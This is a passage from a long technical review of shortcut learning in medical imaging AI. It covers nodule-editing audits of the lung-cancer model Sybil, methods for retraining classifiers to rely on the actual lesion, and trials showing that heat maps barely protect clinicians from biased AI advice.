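The first two mistakes are understandable, because a radiologist would also have worried about those nodules. But in later scans of the second patient, Sybil's predicted risk came mainly from a different nodule. The fourth case is more worrying because the classification hardly depended on the cancer, even though it was correct and would count as a success in any accuracy figure.

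A share near zero could mean that Sybil failed to detect the nodule, that the rest of the scan was enough to produce a high predicted risk, or that the edit left part of the nodule behind. LUNA25 gives only the centre of each nodule, so the researchers removed a sphere around it, which may not cover an irregular tumour. The shares were higher in the second collection, where radiologists had outlined the nodules precisely. More severe disease could also explain the difference, but anyone repeating the audit should first check that the sphere covers the whole nodule.

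AuntMinnie's *Open-source DL model does well for identifying lung cancer risk* reports that in people who had smoked little or not at all, Sybil's AUROC was 0.89 for cancers already visible on the scan and 0.56 for future ones. Sybil must therefore rely heavily on something that accompanies visible cancers, most plausibly the cancers themselves. But *Lung Cancer Risk Prediction in Patients with Persistent Pulmonary Nodules* found an AUROC of only 0.666 for cancer within a year in hospital patients who all had persistent nodules. Sybil may be better at detecting suspicious nodules than at distinguishing malignant nodules from benign ones.

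#### Electrodes, snaps and a chin

Sobieski and colleagues looked for clues other than nodules by replacing the regions where Sybil's attention was highest. Some of these regions lay outside the patient's body. In one benign case, two ECG electrodes stuck to the chest together accounted for half of the predicted risk. Sybil may have learned to associate electrodes with sicker patients.

The audit found that Sybil also responded to objects that looked like the metal snaps of a hospital gown, to an enlarged thyroid gland and to a metal object behind a patient's back. In one scan, part of the patient's chin lowered the predicted risk, perhaps because it resembled a large benign lump.

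As a control, the researchers replaced random parts of the lung that had neither nodules nor high attention. Sybil's predicted risk hardly changed, so it doesn't react to every edit. However, the control doesn't cover edits outside the body. Replacing a piece of bare skin and the air next to it could rule out an artefact there.

The electrode result is strong evidence about that one scan, but it doesn't show how often electrodes affect Sybil. An auditor could find out by removing the electrodes from every scan that has them, or by adding electrodes to scans without them.

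### Moving one nodule around the lung

Inserting nodules makes it possible to test whether the same nodule produces the same risk wherever it is, which can't be done with real patients. The researchers placed each of 20 nodules in each of 12 scans, at about 900 positions per combination, producing about 200,000 edited scans. They recorded how much the nodule raised the log-odds in each one.

The same nodules raised the predicted risk more in the upper lobes than in the middle or lower lobes, but whether they were in the left or right lung made no difference. The upper-lobe effect matches clinical knowledge, since the risk calculators doctors use also count an upper-lobe position as a sign of malignancy.

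Sybil became less sensitive to malignant nodules towards the pleura, the membrane around the lung, while its sensitivity to benign ones stayed about the same. This could be dangerous, because adenocarcinoma, the most common lung cancer, usually grows in the outer part of the lung. The missed cancer in the table is consistent with this pattern, since both nodules lay near the edge.

The average trend was weak. Distance from the pleura explained only 7% of the variation in the nodules' effects, while a model that let both the overall effect and the trend differ between nodules explained 46%. The researchers report p < 0.001, but the 200,000 edits used only 20 nodules in 12 scans, so they amount to far fewer than 200,000 independent results. In a more detailed map of one patient, with over 5,000 insertions of a single malignant nodule, Sybil responded strongly to the nodule at the base of the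 lung, weakly near the pleura and not at all at a third site.

Sobieski and colleagues suspect zero-padding, the zeros that a convolutional network adds around an image so that its kernels can reach the border. They didn't test this, and the explanation seems incomplete, because the chest wall separates the lung from the border of the scan. The editing could also contribute if the model blends an inserted nodule into the chest wall. Radiologists could check this by judging inserted nodules near the pleura separately.

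### Adding disease to chest X-rays

RadEdit and the Sybil audit need outlines, but *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2025) edits a chest X-ray using a short text description instead, such as "left upper lobe mass". It combines two existing image generators without further training, and an edit takes less than two seconds on a good graphics card.

The researchers added each of eight kinds of finding separately to 100 normal X-rays, which gave 800 images. A radiologist and a radiology resident each read half of them. They considered 93% realistic. Six of the findings appeared in 89% to 99% of the images that were supposed to show them. Nodules appeared in only 70% and emphysema in 76%, so the researchers dropped both from the rest of the study. The readers saw no unedited X-rays for comparison, which may have made the edits seem more realistic than they were.

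Cooke and colleagues then tested four published classifiers on normal X-rays before and after adding one finding. They converted each score to a percentile among the classifier's scores for the whole collection. In all four classifiers, adding one finding also changed the scores for others. In Ark+, the less affected of the two large general-purpose models, adding a lung mass raised the scores for the other findings by 20 to 58 percentile points. The researchers conclude that the classifiers use any sign of illness as a shortcut for predicting the others.

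Some of these score changes may have been correct, because without an outline to limit the edit, the generator often added more than the text described. An enlarged heart appeared in 92% of the images meant to show fluid in the lungs, and in 35% to 50% of those meant to show each of the other findings. If the heart looks larger, a higher score for an enlarged heart isn't a mistake. A cleaner test would use only the images in which the readers found the requested change and nothing else.

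The researchers also trained a classifier on both real and edited images. On NIH test images, its AUROC was 3 to 19 points higher than that of a similar network trained only on real images.

### Testing one's own classifier

A developer who has outlines of the nodules can run a removal test with an existing editing model.

1. **Choose the scans in advance.** Include correct and incorrect classifications of both benign and malignant nodules, from patients who weren't in the classifier's training set.
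2. **Remove the nodule with a margin.** Inspect the result for remnants, especially around spiky edges and blood vessels.
3. **Make a sham edit.** Rebuild a piece of healthy lung of the same size in the same scan.
4. **Repeat with a second editing model.** Agreement between two models is better evidence than repeated runs of one.
5. **Report the distribution.** Give the risk before and after each edit for every patient, not just a few striking examples.

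The sham edit shows how much the editing itself changes the predicted risk. Suppose removing a nodule lowers the risk from 0.40 to 0.16, while the sham edit, which rebuilds healthy tissue, lowers it from 0.40 to 0.38. The editing then probably explains about 0.02 of the 0.24 drop. If the sham edit lowered the risk to 0.20, the removal test would provide little evidence about the nodule's effect.

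The sham edit is important because an edit that looks perfect to a radiologist can still contain traces that a network detects. Networks can identify scanners from noise that people can't see, so they may also recognise synthetic tissue. Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that this could happen with their images. But the sham edit controls only for traces that appear in both edits. A nodule that touches the chest wall is harder to replace than one surrounded by lung, so the sham edit should be in a similar place.

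A removal test, like a heat map, doesn't show which property of the nodule mattered, because it removes size, edge and density together. To separate size from the other two, the developer could replace a malignant nodule with a benign one of the same size. If the predicted risk stayed the same, the classifier would probably be responding mostly to size, as many nodule classifiers may do.

Finally, an edit tests only a change that someone thought to make. Sobieski and colleagues found the electrodes because Sybil's attention highlighted them. Heat maps can also suggest regions to edit. But Sybil's attention belongs to only one of its two branches, so researchers who rely on it could miss a clue that affects the prediction through the other.

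Some clues are spread across the scan, so no local edit can remove them. After the researchers had removed all the nodules, Sybil still tended to predict a higher risk for older patients, so it may infer age from the rest of the scan, for example from bone density. Gaur and colleagues note that Sybil's developers could also use the model to identify a person's sex, height, weight and smoking status. The image translation that DeGrave and colleagues used for COVID-19 can change diffuse features, but not one at a time.

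## Training the model to use the lesion

A developer who knows that a classifier relies on a shortcut can change the training data, the images, the loss function or the finished network. The easiest fixes require little more than a record of which images contain the shortcut, while the most laborious require a doctor to outline every lesion or judge edited images one at a time.

### Removing or balancing the clue

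A developer can cut out some clues, such as the ink in the mole photographs. Diseased and healthy images need to be edited the same way, or the black patch where a marker was becomes a new clue.

Nobody can crop out a patient's sex or a scanner's noise, but the developer can break its link with the diagnosis. Suppose there are 1,000 training images, and the clue matches the diagnosis in 95% of them:

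| | Clue present | Clue absent |
|---|---|---|
| Diseased | 475 | 25 |
| Healthy | 25 | 475 |

Removing images until the four groups are equal leaves only 100 of the 1,000. Oversampling keeps every image and shows the network each of the 50 rare ones 19 times as often as the others, but the network may memorise those 50.

Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, tested oversampling on chest X-rays from CheXpert. The task was to detect fluid around the lung, and they deliberately biased the training data so that the patient's sex matched the diagnosis in 95% of images. On a test set with this link reversed, the AUROC was 0.46 after ordinary training and 0.84 after oversampling. On the original test set, oversampling raised it from 0.79 to 0.88. Oversampling helps less when the link is weaker, and on retinal scans with an artificially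 added clue, it helped only once the link reached about 90%.

### Cutting away the rest of the image

To crop or mask an image, researchers need to know where the organ or lesion is, but they don't need a record of the clue. Hossain, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning To Focus*, used a general-purpose segmentation program to outline the relevant anatomy, set all other pixels to zero and trained three network designs on the masked images. Accuracy was 2 to 4 percentage points higher than with whole-image training for bone tumours, but 3 to 7 points lower for tissue slides.

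If accuracy falls, the mask may have removed a shortcut, or it may have removed part of the disease. The segmentation program sometimes found only one of the two lungs when it processed a whole X-ray at once, though processing the image in patches largely solved this. A test on the same dataset can't show whether the model lost a shortcut or part of the disease, because the shortcut still improves accuracy there.

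The size of the outline can also reveal the diagnosis, as it did in the glaucoma experiment. A fixed-size crop avoids that problem, but the classifier can still use other clues inside the crop, such as scanner noise. A person or another program also has to find the nodule in every future patient before the classifier can run.

### Training on outlined lesions

A more direct approach is to show the network where the disease is. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Annotation Granularity for Overcoming Shortcuts in Deep Learning-based Radiograph Diagnosis*, collected 34,501 chest X-rays from 30,561 patients. Two radiologists from a group of ten labelled each image for nine findings and drew boxes around the lesions, and a senior colleague settled disagreements about the boxes. The researchers split the data by patient and used 28,673 images for training and 2,922 for testing.

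They then trained CheXNet, a standard DenseNet-121, on the image labels alone and CheXDet on the boxes. CheXDet first proposes areas that might contain a lesion, then scores each area for each finding. The highest score for a finding becomes the whole image's score for that finding. The table gives the AUROC on the internal test set and on 24,536 X-rays from PadChest, the Spanish collection.

| Finding | CheXNet, internal | CheXDet, internal | CheXNet, PadChest | CheXDet, PadChest |
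|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nodule | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| Mass | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| Fracture | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| Pneumonia | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Tuberculosis | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Aortic calcification | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Fluid around the lung | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

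None of the differences on the internal data was significant, and both models did about as well as three radiologists on a sample of 496 images. On PadChest, CheXDet was significantly better for the first four findings in the table. On a second external collection, from the NIH, it raised the AUROC from 0.68 to 0.80 for nodules and masses together, from 0.51 to 0.67 for fractures, and from 0.84 to 0.87 for pneumothorax. The largest gains were for small lesions that can appear almost anywhere, for which an image label gives the least information about what to look for.

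Training with boxes also helped more than adding images. With a fifth of the training data, CheXDet had an AUROC of 0.73 for nodules on PadChest, compared with 0.66 for CheXNet trained on all of it. Adding 179,919 X-rays from CheXpert to CheXNet's training lowered its score to 0.55. Luo and colleagues take this as a sign that more data doesn't always help, but the labels may be the cause. In internal tests, the extra images hurt performance on nodules, masses, tuberculosis and aortic calcification, and CheXpert has no separate label for any of these four.

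#### Whether the boxes made the difference

The two models differ in design and image size as well as in their annotations. CheXDet received images 768 pixels wide instead of 512, which could help with small lesions. But higher resolution should also have helped on the internal test, where CheXDet was no better at detecting nodules. The boxes are therefore the more likely explanation, or perhaps the design, which forces every score to come from a limited area. Training the same detector at both image sizes, with and without accurate boxes, would separate these effects.

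Luo and colleagues also compared how well the models located lesions. They turned CheXNet's Grad-CAM maps into boxes by keeping everything above 60% of the maximum, and counted a box as correct if its IoU with the radiologists' box was above 0.5. Their score is roughly the chance that a correct box on a lesion gets a higher rating than every false box on an image without that finding. Ties count as half, so under the standard definition a program that draws no boxes scores 0.5.

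| Finding | CheXNet, internal | CheXDet, internal | CheXNet, NIH | CheXDet, NIH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nodule | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| Mass | 0.48 | 0.81 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| Pneumonia | 0.13 | 0.59 | 0.18 | 0.34 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.13 | 0.87 | 0.04 | 0.55 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.28 | 0.96 | 0.08 | 0.79 |
| Fluid around the lung | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.17 | 0.26 |

The researchers conclude that CheXNet relied heavily on patterns other than the disease. The external AUROCs support this better than these scores, which are weak evidence because they compare a model trained to draw boxes with boxes made from a coarse heat map. In one example of an enlarged heart, CheXNet's heat covers only the left side of the heart. That is a sensible location, but a box around half the heart can't have an IoU above 0.5 with a box around the whole heart.

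For nodules, CheXDet's advantage in locating lesions disappeared on the NIH images, where both models scored below a program that marks nothing. So although the boxes improved nodule detection at other hospitals, it isn't clear that they did so by making the model use the right part of the image. Luo and colleagues think CheXDet still used shortcuts to some degree, because its external scores remained below its internal ones.

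### Penalising heat outside the lesion

A developer can keep an ordinary classifier and add a term to the loss that punishes it for responding to the wrong part of the image. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez introduced the best-known version in 2017 as "right for the right reasons". Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, give a form of it that amounts to

L = L_class + λ Σ_i [m_i × ∂ log f(x) / ∂x_i]².

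L_class is the ordinary classification loss, x_i is the brightness of pixel i, and f(x) is the network's output for the image. The mask m_i is 1 for pixels the network should not use and 0 for the rest. It can cover only a known clue or everything outside the lesion. λ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the classification loss.

The penalty acts on the gradient, which measures only how the output responds to small changes. Suppose the output jumps from 0 to 1 when a marker's brightness passes 0.5 and is flat on either side. Real images have either no marker (brightness 0) or a full one (brightness 1). The gradient is zero in both cases, and so is the penalty, yet erasing the marker still reverses the diagnosis. Training can therefore remove the marker from the heat map by flattening the network's response near the training images, even though the network still uses the marker.

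#### Guiding attention to the anatomy

The method that Hossain and colleagues propose, Locus, applies a milder penalty to the Grad-CAM map:

L = L_class + λ × max(0, H_out − H_in).

H_in is the mean heat inside the anatomical mask, and H_out is the mean heat outside it. The penalty applies only when H_out exceeds H_in, so the network can still use some context. The segmentation program produces the masks from text prompts such as "lungs". The first five epochs of training don't include the penalty, and λ rises to 0.1 over the next five.

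Comparing averages makes the penalty very lenient for small lesions. If a lesion fills 2% of the image, with a mean heat of 0.3 inside and 0.1 outside, the penalty is zero. But the lesion's share of all the heat is only

(0.02 × 0.3) / (0.02 × 0.3 + 0.98 × 0.1) ≈ 6%.

The network can also avoid the penalty because each value in a Grad-CAM map depends on a wide patch of the image. The map can therefore highlight the lesion even when a nearby marker determines the network's answer.

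Locus had the highest accuracy in 17 of 18 comparisons across six datasets and three network designs. It was 1 to 10 percentage points more accurate than ordinary training. It beat training on masked images in every comparison, and in all but one it beat a method that pulls the heat map towards outlines drawn by experts.

These results don't show that Locus removes shortcuts, because the researchers didn't test it at another hospital or with a planted clue. When they added blur, noise and changes in brightness and contrast to chest X-rays, Locus lost less accuracy than ordinary training. They split datasets at random if there was no official split, and they don't say whether they kept each patient's images in the same part. Some differences are also tiny. On breast ultrasound, accuracy was 86.7% with ordinary training and between 85.7% and 87.8% with five settings of λ. Those figures match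 84 to 86 correct images out of 98, so the best setting got one more image right than ordinary training.

Sybil is a practical example of the weakness, since it responded to electrodes on the skin even though its training had penalised misplaced attention.

### Separating the disease from the clue

Instead of controlling where the network looks, a developer can control what its features contain. The network produces two short lists of numbers for each image, z₁ for predicting the disease and z₂ for predicting the clue, and training keeps them unrelated:

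L = ½ (L_disease + L_clue) + λ D(z₁, z₂).

D measures how strongly the two lists depend on each other. It can be distance correlation, which measures whether images that are far apart in z₁ also tend to be far apart in z₂, and is zero only if the lists are independent. It can also be mutual information, which a second network has to estimate during training. Adversarial training uses a single list and the loss L_disease − λ L_clue, which is lower when a second classifier can't recover the clue from the features.

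Müller and Berens compared these methods on the chest X-rays described above. The fourth column shows how often a simple classifier correctly predicted the patient's sex from the features meant to represent the disease. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

| Training | AUROC, original test | AUROC, link reversed | Sex recovered | Minutes to train |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.79 | 0.46 | 85% | 6 |
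| Oversampling | 0.88 | 0.84 | 67% | 2 |
| Adversarial | 0.83 | 0.64 | 69% | 19 |
| Distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 | 76% | 14 |
| Distance correlation and oversampling | 0.88 | 0.85 | 54% | 3 |
| Mutual information | 0.88 | 0.85 | 52% | 52 |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 0.74 | 0.49 | 82% | 5 |

On these X-rays, separating the features with distance correlation added almost nothing to oversampling. It helped more on the retinal scans, where the clue was a planted filter that removed a narrow band of fine detail. On the test with the link reversed, the AUROC was 0.74 after ordinary training, 0.90 with oversampling and 0.98 with both methods. It therefore makes sense to try oversampling first and add distance correlation if performance still drops on the reversed test.

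The poor result for maximum mean discrepancy has an explanation that Müller and Berens don't mention. They use it to compare the overall distributions of z₁ and z₂. If the two lists were identical for every image, the measure would be about zero, even though the lists would be completely dependent. The penalty can therefore be low without the lists being separated.

All these methods need a label for the clue in the training images, and the benchmark covers only one clue at a time. Müller and Berens warn that a network may switch to another shortcut when it can no longer use the first.

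### Correcting a trained network

Retraining may be too expensive, or the developer may not have all the original data. Reveal2Revise, a procedure that Pahde and colleagues extended in 2025, starts from the finished network:

1. **Reveal.** Group heat maps or internal features to find unusual behaviour, and have an expert decide whether it is a shortcut.
2. **Model the clue.** Find the direction h in the network's feature space that best separates images with the clue from images without it.
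3. **Revise.** Make the network less sensitive to that direction.
4. **Re-evaluate.** Test the network with and without the clue.

The second step also reduces the labelling work. If a(x) is the list of features for image x, a high value of h · a(x) means the clue is probably present. An expert checks the highest-scoring images and corrects their labels, and the program recalculates h. Pahde and colleagues used this method to find rulers in skin photographs and pacemakers in chest X-rays that the existing labels had missed.

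For the third step, the simplest method is projection, which subtracts the clue from the features:

a′(x) = a(x) − c(x) h.

Subtracting the amount c(x) along h brings the image to the average level of images without the clue. For example, if h has length 1, and an image measures 5 along h while images without the clue average 1, then c is 4. This needs no training, but it also removes any other information carried by the same direction, such as the lesion's colour. A "reactive" version reduces this loss by changing only certain images, such as those that seem to contain the clue. A third option is to retrain briefly with a penalty like the one in "right for the right reasons", but applied to the gradient along h instead of at each pixel. This also works for diffuse clues such as brightness, which no mask can outline.

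#### Four medical tasks

Pahde and colleagues applied the procedure to skin photographs, images from inside the gut, chest X-rays and ECG recordings. Besides the clues already present, such as plasters and insertion tubes, they added an artificial one to a single class in each dataset: a black circle in 20% of melanoma images, a timestamp in 10% of gut images with disease, extra brightness in 10% of X-rays with an enlarged heart, and static in half of the ECGs with a thickened left ventricle. The table gives a ResNet-50's accuracy on clean images after each repair.

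| Repair | Skin | Gut | Chest X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on pixels | 0.84 | 0.97 | Not applicable |
| Penalty along h | 0.86 | 0.97 | 0.82 |
| Projection | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| Reactive projection | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.81 |

Before any repair, the skin classifier's accuracy was 0.87 on clean images and 0.28 when the researchers put the circle in every image. Reactive projection raised accuracy with the circle to 0.60 and left accuracy on clean images unchanged. This is a large improvement, but adding a meaningless circle still lowered accuracy by 27 percentage points.

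#### Five methods with little data

Most correction methods look best when the developer has many images that break the link. Delzer and Bender tested five methods on small datasets where the link was very strong, including in the validation data. They ran the methods that need clue labels twice, once with true labels and once with labels from SpRAy, the program that groups heat maps.

Methods based on explanations generally did better than the two that weren't, deep feature reweighting and Group DRO. Deep feature reweighting retrains only the last layer on a small balanced set, and Group DRO gives more weight to whichever group has the highest loss. Both struggle when a group contains only a few images. SpRAy was an unreliable substitute for manual labels when the features were complex or the rare groups were very small.

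The most consistent method was counterfactual knowledge distillation. A program edits each training image just enough to change the classifier's answer, and a doctor judges whether the edit also changed the correct diagnosis. If the edit changed only a marker, the edited image is added to the training data with its original label. The method doesn't need labels showing which images contain the clue, and it can work even when every diseased training image has the clue and no healthy one does. It does require a doctor's time and good image-editing software. Sidney Bender, who wrote the study with one co-author, also developed the method, so a repeat of the comparison by another group would be useful.

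### Choosing a repair and checking it

The table lists the labels each repair needs and its effect on ordinary test scores. The effects come from different datasets, so they can't be used to rank the repairs.

| Repair | Needs the clue labelled? | Other labels | Effect on ordinary test scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversampling | Yes | None | AUROC up 9 points on biased X-rays |
| Masking | No | Organ or lesion outlines | Accuracy down 7 to up 7 points |
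| Training on boxes | No | A box for every lesion | No significant change |
| Locus | No | Outlines from a program | Accuracy up 1 to 10 points |
| Penalty on pixels | Yes, if the mask covers the clue | A mask for each image | Accuracy down 3 points on skin |
| Feature separation | Yes | None | AUROC down 5 to up 9 points |
| Projection | Yes, in a sample | None | Accuracy down 5 points on skin, unchanged if reactive |

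A lower score on the ordinary test isn't always a reason to reject a repair. If the test set contains the same shortcut as the training data, a classifier that stops using the shortcut should score lower.

The developer also needs a test that the training didn't optimise. If the training penalised the heat map, a better heat map proves little. The same problem affects one measure in the Reveal2Revise study, which counts how often the prediction rises along h. A network trained to be insensitive to h will do well on that measure even if h captures only part of the clue. Accuracy on images with the clue inserted is much better evidence.

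If a developer can add or remove a clue by editing the image, the most direct test is to do so in test images and count how often the diagnosis changes. If 40% of diagnoses change before the repair and 5% afterwards, while editing a random patch of the same size changes 4%, the repair has removed nearly all the dependence on that clue. If 20% still change, it has removed about half. For sex or scanner type, the developer can use a test set in which the link between that attribute and the disease is reversed, as Müller and Berens did.

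For a fair comparison, the developer should also train an unrepaired network for the same number of extra epochs, because extra training alone can change the results. The repaired network may now rely on another shortcut, so the developer should repeat both the search for other clues and the test at an outside hospital.

Choosing the repair's settings, such as λ, requires validation images that break the link between the clue and the disease, and these are often scarce. Delzer and Bender found that this scarcity made the choice unreliable. With five diseased validation images that lack the clue, one image changes the detection rate in that group by 20 percentage points. It may be worth collecting more such images before trying a more elaborate repair.

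## Showing heat maps to clinicians

Some developers and regulators hope that heat maps will protect patients once a classifier is in use. A doctor who sees heat on the ribs instead of the lung could recognise the mistake and ignore the prediction. This works only if the map shows what the classifier used, and the doctor notices the problem and trusts the prediction less. Maps often fail to show what the classifier used, as Adebayo and colleagues found in 2022 when they planted false clues. In the best-known trial with clinicians, the maps plainly showed the wrong feature, but most of the harm remained.

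### A trial with deliberately biased models

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each read up to nine cases of acute respiratory failure, with the patient's symptoms, examination, laboratory results and chest X-ray. For each case, they judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause. According to The Hospitalist, the first two cases came without AI predictions, the next six came with them, and the last came with advice from an imaginary colleague.

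The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see six AI predictions with heat maps and 231 to see the predictions alone. Three of the predictions came from a standard model and three from a biased one. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one biased model, which predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for patients aged 80 or older. Its heat maps came from a network trained to predict age, and they highlighted features outside the lungs, such as bone density.

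| Predictions | Accuracy without heat maps | Accuracy with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline, both groups) | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| Standard model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The biased predictions lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without heat maps and 9.1 with them. The difference was not significant, with a 95% interval from −2.7 to 7.2 points. The maps may have helped a little, but even at the top of that interval, more than a third of the drop in accuracy would remain. Without maps, most of the drop came from clinicians diagnosing a disease that the patient didn't have.

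The figures also give a rough idea of how much bias would cancel the benefit of the AI. If a share q of the predictions is biased, the average gain with heat maps is

4.4 × (1 − q) − 9.1 × q,

which reaches zero at q ≈ 33%. Without heat maps, the gain disappears at about 20%. The gap between 20% and 33% could easily be due to chance.

Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had expected participants to notice such obvious maps and stop relying on the model. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that two-thirds of them were unaware that AI could be systematically biased by patient demographics. That may be one reason the maps didn't have the expected effect. Clinicians trained to look for such bias might do better.

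The trial was an online survey, so nobody's treatment depended on the answers. The participants were younger than average for their professions, and they were not radiologists, who might read the maps more critically. Each participant saw only three biased predictions and so had little chance to learn that something was wrong. The cases without AI always came first, so practice or fatigue could have affected the comparison with the baseline, though not the comparison between the two groups. The problem might be worse in real clinical work. An editorial quoted by AuntMinnie suggests that time pressure would add to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice over one's own judgement.

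### Radiologists follow wrong advice too

Experience only partly protects radiologists from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 40 mammogram cases, 12 of them with a deliberately wrong AI suggestion. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of cases correctly when the AI was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

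Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions*, tested whether heat maps reduce this effect. They asked 92 radiologists to score both breasts in 15 mammogram examinations from 1 to 5, where a higher score means greater suspicion of cancer. Eight of the 30 AI suggestions were wrong. One group saw only the suggestions, a second could also open a heat map, and a third could open the heat map and a chart of features such as shape and density. Four more groups had both explanations, and three of them first watched a video about the strengths of medical AI, its weaknesses, or both.

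The radiologists were right 78% of the time when the suggestion was right and 28% when it was wrong. Neither the explanations nor the videos made a significant difference to their errors, even though they opened the heat maps in 83% of the cases where they could.

This experiment is weaker evidence against heat maps than it first appears. It divided 92 people into seven groups of only about 13 each. A senior radiologist drew the maps by hand to mark the areas most likely to be abnormal, so the experiment tested plausible maps rather than maps that exposed a shortcut. The wrong suggestions were also always for the same breasts, which may have been harder to score anyway.

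A 2024 study by a team from Johns Hopkins University and the University of Maryland avoided that last problem by randomly varying which chest X-rays came with wrong advice. The 220 participants, 132 of them in radiology and the rest in internal or emergency medicine, each read eight X-rays, normally six with correct advice and two with wrong advice. The study also compared two types of explanation. A "local" explanation was a box around the area that had supposedly informed the advice, and a "global" one was a typical X-ray of the suggested diagnosis, shown for comparison.

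| Explanation | Physicians' accuracy, advice correct | Physicians' accuracy, advice wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Box on the image (local) | 92.8% | 23.6% |
| Typical example (global) | 85.3% | 26.1% |

Boxes worked better than examples when the advice was right, but when it was wrong, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Physicians also agreed with the advice faster when they saw a box, whether or not the advice was correct. The researchers call this "simple trust", or reliance without verification. It saves time but leaves doctors less time to notice an error.

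One wrong suggestion was a lung nodule on an X-ray that actually showed a hard-to-see rib fracture. Only 8 of the 58 physicians who received it (14%) gave the right diagnosis, compared with 87 of the 161 (54%) who received the correct suggestion.

Every group in the study got an explanation, so the results can't show whether a box is better than no explanation. Radiologists drew the boxes and chose the examples, and a real heat map would usually locate disease less precisely than a radiologist does. Three-quarters of the participants were still in residency training.

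### Explanations for lung nodules

The most favourable result for nodules comes from *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, the study with the unusually high overlap scores. Three radiologists assessed scans without Grad-CAM and then again with it. Their accuracy on 912 images rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, or from about 30 errors to one, and reading time fell by about a quarter.

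However, the radiologists read the same scans both times, so they may have improved because they had already seen them. Familiarity could also explain the shorter reading time. A fair test would have half of the readers start with the heat maps, leave several weeks between readings, and include a condition with the model's prediction but no map. The maps in this study also nearly always marked the lesion, so the result is weak evidence of how radiologists perform when the maps miss it.

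In *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model*, Gallée, Lisson and colleagues (2024) showed six radiologists 36 nodules from LIDC-IDRI, half of which the model had classified wrongly. For a third of the nodules, the radiologists saw only the model's malignancy prediction. For another third, they also saw scores for features such as roundness and spikiness, and for the rest they saw the prediction, the scores and example images of each feature.

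When the model was right, the radiologists were more accurate with more explanation. When it was wrong, they were less accurate with scores and examples than with the prediction alone, and they tended to be more confident in the model. Scores without examples made little difference to their accuracy when the model was wrong. The radiologists saw different nodules with each type of explanation, and only six wrong predictions per type, so some of these differences may be due to the nodules. They also saw a single slice instead of the full scan, which may have made them more willing to accept advice.

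These explanations describe a nodule in radiologists' own terms, so they should be easier to check than a coloured patch. If they can still make a wrong answer more convincing, clearer explanations alone won't solve the problem. *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists’ Trust* also compared AI output with and without explanations for lung nodules on CT, and found no significant effect on radiologists' assessments.

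Heat maps can still help with the narrower task of checking individual lesions. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, radiologists staging lung cancer used attribution maps this way, and lost confidence in the AI when the maps exposed errors. But the maps didn't let them check how the system had reached the overall stage. A radiologist can see when a map highlights a normal blood vessel, but will find it much harder to see that a correctly marked tumour has received the wrong stage for a bad reason.

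### More trust, little extra accuracy

Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations (*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, 2026). Explanations increased trust in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it directly, and 23 of the 34 that measured diagnostic decisions reported an improvement. Only six studies tested safety directly, for example by including wrong predictions, and two of those had a positive result.

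The count for diagnostic decisions probably overstates the benefit of explanations, because some studies compare AI plus an explanation with no AI. The review cites one such study, of 35 neurosurgeons, as a positive example. Their accuracy in grading brain tumours rose from 82.5% without AI to 87.7% with its predictions, and to 88.5% when SmoothGrad heat maps were added. The second increase was not statistically significant, so nearly all the improvement came from the predictions. Of the decisions the neurosurgeons changed after seeing the explanations, 31% were changed to a wrong answer.

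Results from hospitals are mixed. Emergency physicians who saw AI predictions with Grad-CAM maps during routine COVID-19 work did not change their diagnoses, but a system for grading narrowed neck arteries improved diagnosis at three centres. Ud Din and colleagues consider example-based explanations more promising than heat maps, which seems premature because the participants in their strongest study of examples weren't medical experts, and example images helped mislead the radiologists in the nodule study.

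Showing the model's certainty may be more useful than showing its heat map. In *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists’ performance in BI-RADS 4 classification*, a heat map alone did not improve radiologists' accuracy on suspicious breast lesions, but a heat map with a certainty score raised it by 2.8 percentage points. The radiologists found the maps unintuitive at first because the heat lay mainly along the edge of the tumour. A certainty score can also mislead, because a classifier that relies on a shortcut can give a wrong answer with a high score.

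*A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) surveyed 33 physicians and found that 88% agreed that AI should explain its diagnosis, yet half of the participants trusted false diagnoses across the explanations tested. A radiologist interviewed for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* said that the heat map "helps boost my confidence, because I can see what it saw", but a single map can't justify that confidence.

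### One patient or thousands of images

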